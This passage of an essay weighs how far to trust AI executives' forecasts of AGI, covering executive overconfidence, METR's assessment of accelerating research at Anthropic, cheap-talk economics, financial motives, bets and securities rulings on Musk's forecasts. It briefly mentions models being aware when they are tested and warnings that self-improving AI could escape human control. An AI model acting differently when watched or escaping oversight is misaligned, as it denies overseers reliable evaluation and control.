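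The executives also seemed overconfident about their own firms' projects. Their ranges for the projects' returns implied a volatility of 5.3%, while the volatility of returns on capital among listed companies was 36.5%, according to the researchers' summary published by CEPR, a network of economists. This is weaker evidence than their stock market forecasts, because the researchers compared the ranges with a benchmark and did not check how the projects turned out. But the executives with the narrowest ranges for the market also tended to have the narrowest for their own projects, which suggests that the narrow ranges came more from a habit of mind than from a lack of information about shares.

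Overconfidence may help people reach the top. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and end up either in charge or out of a job, while more cautious managers stay in middle positions. If the theory is right, famous founders should be more overconfident than executives in general.

The finding carries over to AI only in part. The study surveyed chief financial officers, not founders of technology companies, although a Japanese study of chief executives found almost the same figure, 36.3%. Only 5% to 8% of the people invited to a typical American survey replied. Share prices are also unusually hard to predict, and the capabilities of AI systems may follow steadier trends. Above all, the study gives no reason to trust researchers more than executives. Ben-David and colleagues note that the ranges students give in experiments are too narrow to a similar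 degree, and that doctors and psychologists are overconfident too, so executives seem to share a common human failing despite their success.

The financial executives' record is still a reason to widen any range that an executive gives for AI. They needed ranges about three times as wide as the ones they gave. Musk said at Davos that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, a margin of one year for something that had never happened before. Nobody knows the right multiple for AI, and since the financial executives were surprised in both directions, a wider range should allow for earlier dates as well as later ones. An executive who says that AGI is at least ten years away may be just as overconfident.

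### When following the best record backfires

Even if somebody compiled a complete and fair record for every forecaster, listening to whoever had the best one could make a community less accurate. The philosopher Alice Huang found in a computer simulation, described in *Track Records*, that this can happen.

Her simulated scientists all try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20%. At each step every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some more carelessly than others. She then predicts the next toss, and everyone can see the average Brier score of everyone else's predictions so far. Scientists also take advice from those with the best scores. Some consult only the top 5% and others anyone in the top half. Each then forms her new belief by a simple rule:

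new belief = c × (belief from her own toss) + (1 − c) × (average belief of her advisers),

where c is between 0 and 1 and differs from one scientist to another. In a comparison group, c is always 1, so the scientists rate one another but never take advice.

The scientists who took advice were less accurate, averaged over 600 runs, than those who did not. Their opinions of one another also became much less reliable for judging who was right.

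After a few tosses, some scientists have good scores only because they were lucky. Others copy them, errors included, and soon most of the community believes much the same thing. Nobody can then use the scores to tell who is best, because nearly everyone is making the same predictions. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who predicts 70% will have an average squared error of 0.2100 in the long run, and someone who predicts 72% will have 0.2104. It would take an enormous number of tosses to tell them apart.

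Alice Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved somewhat when half of the scientists picked their advisers at random. It improved a lot when everyone took no advice until the 51st toss, because by then the scores reflected more skill than luck.

The model is very simple, and it doesn't show that track records are useless. In the comparison group, they became a good guide to accuracy because nobody's beliefs had influenced anyone else's. She also discusses a similar model by other researchers, in which people learn more slowly whom to trust and the community does well. She was also studying scientists who advise one another, and a member of the public who reads forecasters' records and keeps quiet doesn't make the forecasters less independent.

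People who forecast AI listen to one another and have far fewer than fifty results to go on. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to see, around 2019, that AI systems would keep improving as companies gave them more computing power and data. That was an excellent call, and it is one reason people now take his predicted dates seriously. But a single good call, like a single successful company, may owe much to luck. If AI becomes superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, as Musk has predicted, he will gain similar authority from one success, and his next forecast will probably get more attention than his record deserves.

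## What business leaders know that outsiders do not

A person with a poor forecasting record may still be worth listening to if they have information the public lacks. This argument from inside information has three premises.

1. Heads of AI companies see unreleased models, internal test results, computing budgets and revenue.
2. This evidence bears on when advanced AI will arrive.
3. The leaders understand what they see and report it faithfully.
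4. Therefore their timeline claims deserve more weight than those of equally able people who see only public evidence.

None of the argument's premises concerns a research record. If the argument works, access could substitute for such a record, and Altman's forecasts would gain as much credibility as Amodei's.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely test the first two premises, because companies keep the evidence private. The best exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

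The information Anthropic showed METR included test scores for internal models, the computing power used in training, measures of how efficient the training methods had become, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list that the blogger Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of the models had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This confirms most of the first premise for Anthropic, and other AI companies presumably keep similar records. Revenue was not on METR's list, but any chief executive sees the company's own accounts.

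METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, where a grader can clearly tell success from failure. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

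METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speed-up. Its staff guessed that by October, AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. They saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but they were not confident and had changed their minds about such bottlenecks several times.

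Evidence about speed bears on when advanced AI will arrive, as the second premise requires, but it can't give a date without an estimate of how much work remains. Suppose AGI was ten years away at Anthropic's old pace. It would be five years away at a steady 2 times that pace, almost eight at 1.3 times, and a little over three at 3 times. METR's work helps choose among those answers, but it does not show whether AGI was five, ten or thirty years away at the old pace, or whether progress on well-specified tasks leads to AGI at all.

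The unreleased models made a modest difference to the estimate. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 partly because it could include newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The rise is well within METR's margin of error. But the unreleased models also made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then gone back to its usual pace.

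### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can read that METR found no major obstacle in the coming year, but they can't examine the evidence for it. That finding matters more to a timeline claim than last year's test scores do. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

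Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. His defence is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word.

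METR's word is still better evidence than a chief executive's. METR controlled its own conclusions and said where the redactions mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR was not fully independent, because it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticizing redactions.

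### Reading the evidence and reporting it

The third premise is the weakest. Even people who study Anthropic's progress full time found the internal evidence hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, its employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and a person can work much faster without the company improving its models any faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up but still has to wait for a training run.

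METR had criticized such surveys before. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said a staff survey's results were of little use for judging the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers from people about how much AI helps them.

Executives can misread harder numbers too. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what it would mean for researchers to produce eight times as much code as before. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending much of the saved time on other work because extra code was of limited value. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, but extra code was valuable enough for researchers to produce a lot more of it. An executive who saw only the eightfold increase could not tell which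 was true. Similarly, Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of code, as Amodei forecast, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort.

Some leaders know that their information is poor. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that one of his priorities for the year was getting better data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog.

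A leader who understands the evidence must also report it faithfully. In the best-documented case, the public statement was too cautious, although leaders may have financial motives for exaggerating. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below double and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

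METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was literally consistent with its private estimate, but it omitted what a forecaster would most want to know, which is how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

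Zvi draws a more favourable lesson about insiders. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and METR largely agreed once it had seen the data. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi asks why outsiders had not seen it coming. The episode is a reason to take insiders more seriously when they describe what is happening now, but it is weaker evidence about their dates for AGI, which METR did not assess.

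### The forecasts of January 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, the heads of three leading AI companies all became more confident that AGI was near. In November Altman said only that the rate of progress was continuing, but by January he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Hassabis said in the autumn that AGI could be as little as ten years away, and in January he said it was probably three to five years away. Amodei said in January that he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was close, and expected it in two or three years.

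New evidence is the most obvious explanation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. In December it announced o3, which outscored people with doctorates on hard science questions in their own fields and solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a test on which earlier models had solved almost none. The method worked best where a computer could check the answers, and a company could use a model's correct solutions to train the next model. Someone who understood this had good reason to expect fast progress to continue.

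By January, however, little of this was secret. The public could use o1, OpenAI had announced o3's scores, and that month the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that reproduced many of o1's results. OpenAI's head start had come earlier. The AI safety researchers Buck and Anders say in *How useful is the information you get* that the o1 project existed by November 2023, ten months before o1's release. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals knew about the method. If secret evidence had driven the change, Altman should have become more confident months before Amodei and Hassabis. But all three publicly expressed more confidence at about the same time, after anyone could read the results.

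Competition explains the timing less well. The companies were competing for money and staff in November, when Altman was more restrained, as well as in January, when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project costing more than $100 billion. Imitation is harder to rule out, because each of the three could hear what the others were saying, and a chief executive may not want to predict the latest date.

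At least one of the leaders seems to have overreacted, since by August 2025 Hassabis was again saying five to ten years. Buck and Anders think that OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. If so, anyone accurately reporting what OpenAI knew would have sounded more cautious during 2025.

AI then improved very quickly in 2026, which supports the direction of the January forecasts. But METR found that Anthropic's progress was slower for most of 2025 and sped up only around October, so no leader can have seen the speed-up in January. The leaders seem to have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the reasoning models, though competition or imitation may have affected how far they moved their dates. Since they were reacting to much the same public results, their three statements should count as little more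 evidence than one would.

### Borrowed credibility

A business leader who repeats his researchers' views, as Grundmann's Max repeats Andrew's, relies on their credibility, so a listener should compare the details of his claims with what those researchers say under their own names. If the researchers expect AI to automate most coding within three years and the chief executive says that AGI will arrive within three years, they are predicting different events on the same timeline.

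Accounts from Anthropic agree on the direction of AI's effect on AI research. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei said that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was driving progress. Two months later, McCandlish said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the staff METR interviewed said the same. Amodei has his own research record and doesn't need to rely on that of his staff, but Altman's or Musk's claims can be compared with those of their researchers in the same way.

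Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, Brinsa reports. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that AI had made it practical to try many experiments that people used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. METR's team also disagreed among themselves after seeing the same data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A chief executive who announced that AI had doubled his company's pace would be presenting one side of this disagreement as settled.

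The available comparison is weaker for Altman. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying that it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This shows that Altman is not speaking only for himself when he predicts rapid progress, but a company goal doesn't show how likely OpenAI's researchers think it is to be met. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development and Altman did not, but they may have differed over what to do rather than over when AGI will arrive.

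A business leader can accurately report what an eminent researcher at their company believes and still be wrong, because the researcher may be wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 could correctly answer that the object would move.

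### How long the lead lasts

Buck and Anders estimated how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a leading AI company. Their median guess in 2026 was 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company employees they had asked. The guess is for a well-connected researcher who hears industry rumours and wants information useful for making AI safe. Most people are further behind, and a chief executive knows more than an ordinary employee.

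Insiders used to have a longer lead over outsiders. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. More recently, Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after staff began using it, though it did not release the model at the time. Another measure of the lead is how soon other companies catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

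A lead of 2.5 months helps much more with a short forecast than a long one, because it covers about a fifth of the next year but only 2% of the next decade. People inside a company may already be using its next public model, and they know how much computing power the company has reserved for the one after that, but they haven't seen the models of 2035. Even with access to Anthropic's internal forecasts, METR limited its statement about bottlenecks to the next 12 months.

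Insiders sometimes learn a general rule before everyone else, which could improve a longer-range forecast. Buck and Anders say that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published the rule, and that knowing it would have helped outsiders predict progress. But they also say that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most employees of American AI companies had expected.

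Insiders' lead over outsiders may grow again. Buck and Anders expect competition to keep pushing companies to release models quickly for now. But if one company got well ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it could keep its best models for its own use. Two months of secret progress would also matter more if progress were faster. Inside information would then be more valuable and harder for outsiders to check.

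### Executives without this access

Even the head of an AI company has an inside view of only that company. In January 2025 Hassabis knew how close DeepMind was to solving a Millennium problem, but OpenAI solved it first. Musk sees SpaceX's unreleased models, but in September 2026 he was still hoping to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. He should therefore learn less from those models about how soon AI will reach a new level than Altman and Amodei learn from their own companies' models.

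Executives elsewhere have a much weaker claim to inside information. Investors such as Andreessen may see private accounts and demonstrations, but companies seeking investment choose what to show in those demonstrations. Gates doesn't run an AI company. Krishna, the head of IBM, could reasonably speak about how ordinary firms use AI, but that experience gives him little knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased models.

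Huang is an expert on computing power, and he also has private information about it because he sees chip orders years before the data centres open. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so someone watching chip orders could have missed it. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company supported him, and Huang disagreed. Huang may have had good reasons, but he had not seen the internal test results that the others had seen.

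## Financial interest and the cost of being wrong

The heads of AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, but what outsiders believe also affects how much money they make or lose. How much this should reduce a listener's trust depends on what the speaker wants the listener to do and what the speaker would lose by being wrong.

### What a costless statement can convey

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Nearly everything an executive says on a podcast is cheap talk. Such talk can still be useful when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when a passer-by gives a tourist directions.

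Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that one person can tell another everything if they want the same thing, but talk conveys nothing if they want opposite things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between. In its model, a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into, and the ranges get fewer and wider as the two people's interests move apart.

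Suppose a chief executive knows how much investment his company's technology justifies. An investor knows only that the figure is between zero and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. The investor wants to put in exactly the justified amount. The executive likes running a bigger company, so he wants $10 billion more than that. If the investor believed whatever figure he heard, the executive would add $10 billion to the true one. The investor expects this, so he won't believe exact figures.

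The executive can still be credible if he gives a vaguer message, saying "low" if the true figure is below $30 billion and "high" if it is above. The investor then invests the middle of that range, $15 billion or $65 billion. When the true figure is exactly $30 billion, the executive wants $40 billion, and both investments miss that by $25 billion. He prefers the smaller investment when the true figure is below $30 billion and the larger one when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. The table shows the most he can convey for different gaps, if both people's losses grow with the square of the error.

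| How much more the executive wants | The most he can convey |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The exact figure |
| $5 billion | One of three ranges: $0–13 billion, $13–47 billion or $47–100 billion |
| $10 billion | One of two ranges: $0–30 billion or $30–100 billion |
| $25 billion or more | Nothing |

This executive still cares about the truth, since he doesn't want $100 billion for a worthless technology. Another executive might gain from every dollar of investment, whether or not his forecast comes true. Suppose the investor gives AGI within five years a 30% chance, and the second executive has seen evidence that settles the question. If saying "within five years" brings in money, he will say it whatever the evidence shows, so the investor should stay at 30%.

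Real listeners can't be sure how honest a speaker is. Suppose the investor thinks that half of such executives would admit to a later date even though it cost them money. The executive is then certain to say "within five years" if it is true and has a 50% chance of saying it if it is false. The first probability divided by the second, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 2. The investor's estimate should rise to

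(0.30 × 1) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 46%.

If the executive instead says that AGI is more than five years away, the investor learns far more, because in this example nobody says so unless it is true.

These examples leave out the fact that executives speak to the same investors year after year and may want to protect their reputations, and that many listeners don't think about motives at all. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify the speaker's claims. METR's staff, who examined Anthropic's internal data, were closer to that end than any podcast listener is.

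### Who gains from which claim

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company raise money, because investors pay more for a product that will soon be able to do most work. It probably helps with hiring too. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI surpassing top human experts would "become widely available within a few years", according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*. Such a prediction can also distract from a current problem. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) suggested in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Musk's optimism about AI may have drawn attention away from the faults in Tesla's self-driving software.

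A warning can lead to rules that hurt competitors. In 2023 Altman proposed that a government body license AI development, and critics replied that this could give a handful of companies a near-monopoly, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Amodei has called for limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Huang publicly rebuked him for it, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recounts. Such limits would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and cost Nvidia sales. Each man took the side that suited his company, so his choice of side is weak evidence about China or AI.

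Warnings may also make a product seem impressive. After Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the linguist Emily Bender called it a media stunt that "paints their tech as way more powerful and effective than it is". She also thought it distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as polluting the information people rely on and stealing creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint about OpenAI in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*.

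Reassuring people about AI protects sales and makes new regulation less likely. In 2023, a writer for *The New Yorker* told Huang, who was selling most of the chips that AI companies used, that he feared AI would make humanity obsolete. Huang answered, "It's no different than how microwaves work." Zuckerberg's motive is better documented. Metz, who reported on the 2014 dinner where Zuckerberg tried to calm Musk down, also wrote that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

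### Whether the warnings are marketing

Someone can have a motive for making a claim and still believe it, and the claim may still be true. Critics who call executives' warnings marketing are questioning their sincerity, which can be checked against how the executives have behaved.

For most of the boom that followed ChatGPT, the heads of the largest technology companies generally played down the danger of AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Among the current heads of the largest companies, only Musk was saying outright that AI might wipe out humanity. If predicting catastrophe were good for business, more of them should have done it. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI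 and Anthropic. A young laboratory needed donors, recruits and journalists to believe that its work was momentous, while Microsoft had cautious corporate customers to keep.

Altman's statements also fit the marketing explanation poorly. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when he had a hugely successful product to sell, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". An essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. If the warnings sold the product, he should have made more of them as he had more to sell. A cynic could reply that Altman warned people while he was recruiting staff and donors who worried about AI, and stopped once his main audience was customers and investors. He may also simply have changed his mind. We can't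 tell from his record which of these happened, but it suggests that his earliest warnings are the least likely to have been sales talk.

The argument that companies warn of danger in order to get burdensome regulation is weaker. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Companies with that motive should have welcomed the bill, unless they wanted only rules that they had helped to design.

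An employee of one leading AI company told a journalist about discussing extinction with nearly all the important people there "in very private settings", and said their concern was usually genuine. An anonymous insider is not a strong witness, but this account is some evidence against the view that executives' warnings are marketing.

Defenders of the executives sometimes treat the warnings as especially credible because they are *statements against interest*. People rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them, and American courts admit some second-hand evidence for that reason. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the 2023 statement "without precedent" for entrepreneurs talking about their own technology, IT Brew reports.

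Whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest depends on its content. "AI could end humanity" may put off some customers, but it also implies that the speaker's product is important, and the speaker can say it without blaming any particular company. A call for rules that bind everyone hurts the speaker less than it seems to, because competitors have to obey them too. An admission that the speaker's own product has a specific fault is much harder to explain as salesmanship. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models' awareness of being tested is a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge how safe they are. That admission deserves more weight than a general warning about extinction.

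### Whether conduct matches the warning

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement nicknamed "MisAnthropic". Its signers said the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026), and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while quietly weakening its promises (ABC Color, *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura*, 2026).

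The central example was from February 2026, when, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause its own development if its safety measures were inadequate, regardless of what its competitors did. In 2023 it had made a smaller promise, to define its fourth safety level before releasing any model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released such a model in May 2025, before it had fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had made the original promise outdated.

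More recent conduct is also mixed. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Wang and Soni also report that in a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research to safety work.

None of this proves that Amodei doesn't believe his own warnings. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone could still build it if he expects somebody less careful to build it otherwise. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has said that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it can't slow down alone. But a company that wants to win and finds the warnings useful might behave the same way. The promise to pause alone was valuable evidence of sincerity because it could have cost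 Anthropic a great deal of money. Now that the company has dropped it, there is less evidence that its leaders take the danger as seriously as they say.

The signers have different motives. Some want AI to go faster and others want it to slow down, and they include co-founders of Hugging Face and Musk's xAI, which have both competed with Anthropic in some way. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that they were judging the company's conduct and had not tested its models. Their statement is therefore relevant to how far to trust Anthropic, but hardly relevant to whether the dangers it describes are real.

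### Researchers' interests

Researchers can have a financial interest in AI too, so preferring them to executives doesn't avoid the problem. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah are co-founders of Anthropic with serious research records, and each owns more than 200 million of its shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. At $83 a share, the price the press reported before trading began, 200 million shares would be worth over $16 billion. When McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's report, he had far more money at stake than most business leaders who talk about AI.

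The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Yann LeCun called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, so he was criticizing a competitor. He had also argued for years that language models were a dead end, and few people want to be proved wrong about a view they have defended that long. Academics without shares still need grants and students, and those who study AI risk will find both more easily if the public is worried.

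A person's salary doesn't always determine what they say. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10% while his employer was preparing to sell shares. For him, as for Altman or Huang, it is useful to ask what he gains if people believe him and whether he would have said the same if he stood to lose by it.

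### Interviews, bets, contracts and oaths

An executive who gives a wrong date in an interview usually loses only some reputation, and sometimes not even that. Newspapers still report Musk's new dates for AGI, even though his earlier ones were wrong.

A bet puts a price on error. In May 2022, after Musk said that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. To win, Musk would need AI to pass at least three of five tests:

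1. Explain what is going on in a film.
2. Answer questions about a novel's plot and characters.
3. Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The technology and business writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on a website. Musk didn't reply. Wadhwa and Marcus concluded that he should either take the bet or admit that his statements were "off-the-cuff hunches".

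Musk's silence is weaker evidence than they suggest. With equal stakes *S* and a probability *p* of winning, the expected gain is

p × S − (1 − p) × S = (2p − 1) × S.

If Musk thought AGI by 2029 was 60% likely, a $500,000 bet was worth $100,000 to him on average, which is too little to interest one of the richest people alive. A bet tests sincerity only if the stake matters to the person making it. Refusing one also has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. AI can now discuss novels in detail, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows that it can write mathematics that a computer can check. Musk would therefore have a good chance of winning if he had accepted.

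Bets are useless for the most extreme warnings because nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. Financial markets have the same limitation. When thezvi compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds, he noted that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Signing a contract puts more money at stake than offering a bet. By November 2026 Anthropic had contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A company would be unlikely to take on that much unless it expected huge demand for AI, so the figure is better evidence of its leaders' confidence than any interview. But that confidence is about demand over the next several years, and it could be well founded even if AGI never arrives. Most of the money also belongs to other people, so if demand disappoints, shareholders and lenders will bear most of the loss, while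 the founders will already have become rich. Owing so much also gives the company a stronger reason to keep investors optimistic.

In May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a United States Senate subcommittee in favor of licensing. A witness commits perjury only by stating something he doesn't believe, so Altman faced no criminal penalty for an honest mistake about the future. An oath does more to support what an executive says about his company's past, because others may have records that would expose a lie.

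### What courts said about Musk's forecasts

Investors can sue an American company that misleads them, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act created a *safe harbor* for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts. According to the law firm Proskauer, it protects a forecast that comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or one whose speaker doesn't know it to be false. Congress wanted executives to be able to discuss their plans without being sued whenever a plan failed.

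The protection is broad. In 2017 Musk said that Tesla would produce 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had suggested to him that the goal was unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still sided with Tesla in 2021, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021).

Courts also refuse to punish *puffery*, which is praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Both rules mattered when investors sued Tesla and Musk over statements made between 2019 and 2023 about self-driving cars. A federal district court in California dismissed the case in September 2024. The table shows how the judge treated some of the statements, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025) and Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over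 Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*.

| Statement | How the court treated it |
|---|---|
| Self-driving would be available "aspirationally by the end of the year" | Protected forecast, and also puffery |
| Teslas were "absurdly safe" and Autopilot was "superhuman" | Puffery |
| "It's really hard to have a serious injury in a Tesla" | Specific enough to check, but the investors hadn't shown it was false |

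Musk celebrated the ruling, writing that "justice prevails". Electrek noted that he had won partly because his lawyers persuaded the judge that some of his timelines were "too vague for an investor to rely on".

The investors appealed and lost again in December 2025. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges found that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions. To win on those, the investors generally had to show that he didn't honestly believe them, but they failed to do so. Tesla had told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". The investors also argued that he needed a high share price to pay for Twitter, but the judges held that a financial motive wasn't enough to show an intent to deceive. The decision sets no precedent, and the judges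 later declined to reconsider it.

The courts dismissed the investors' case against Musk before trial because the investors hadn't alleged enough to suggest he was lying, so they never decided whether his forecasts were reasonable. A motive can still be a good reason to discount a forecast, even if it isn't enough to prove fraud in court.

Claims about what a product can already do are legally riskier than forecasts. In a suit over Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, a judge found in 2026 that investors had adequately alleged some misstatements about whether Cruise could run a fully driverless business without more research. She released General Motors and its executives because they hadn't made those statements themselves, according to Bloomberg Tax's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). An executive who tells investors "we have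 achieved AGI" therefore takes more legal risk than one who promises it for next year, at least if he defines AGI in a way that somebody can check.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over an important false statement in the filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover these first sales, though courts give some protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings. A false statement about the future of AI could therefore cost Anthropic more in its S-1 than anywhere else its leaders have discussed the subject.

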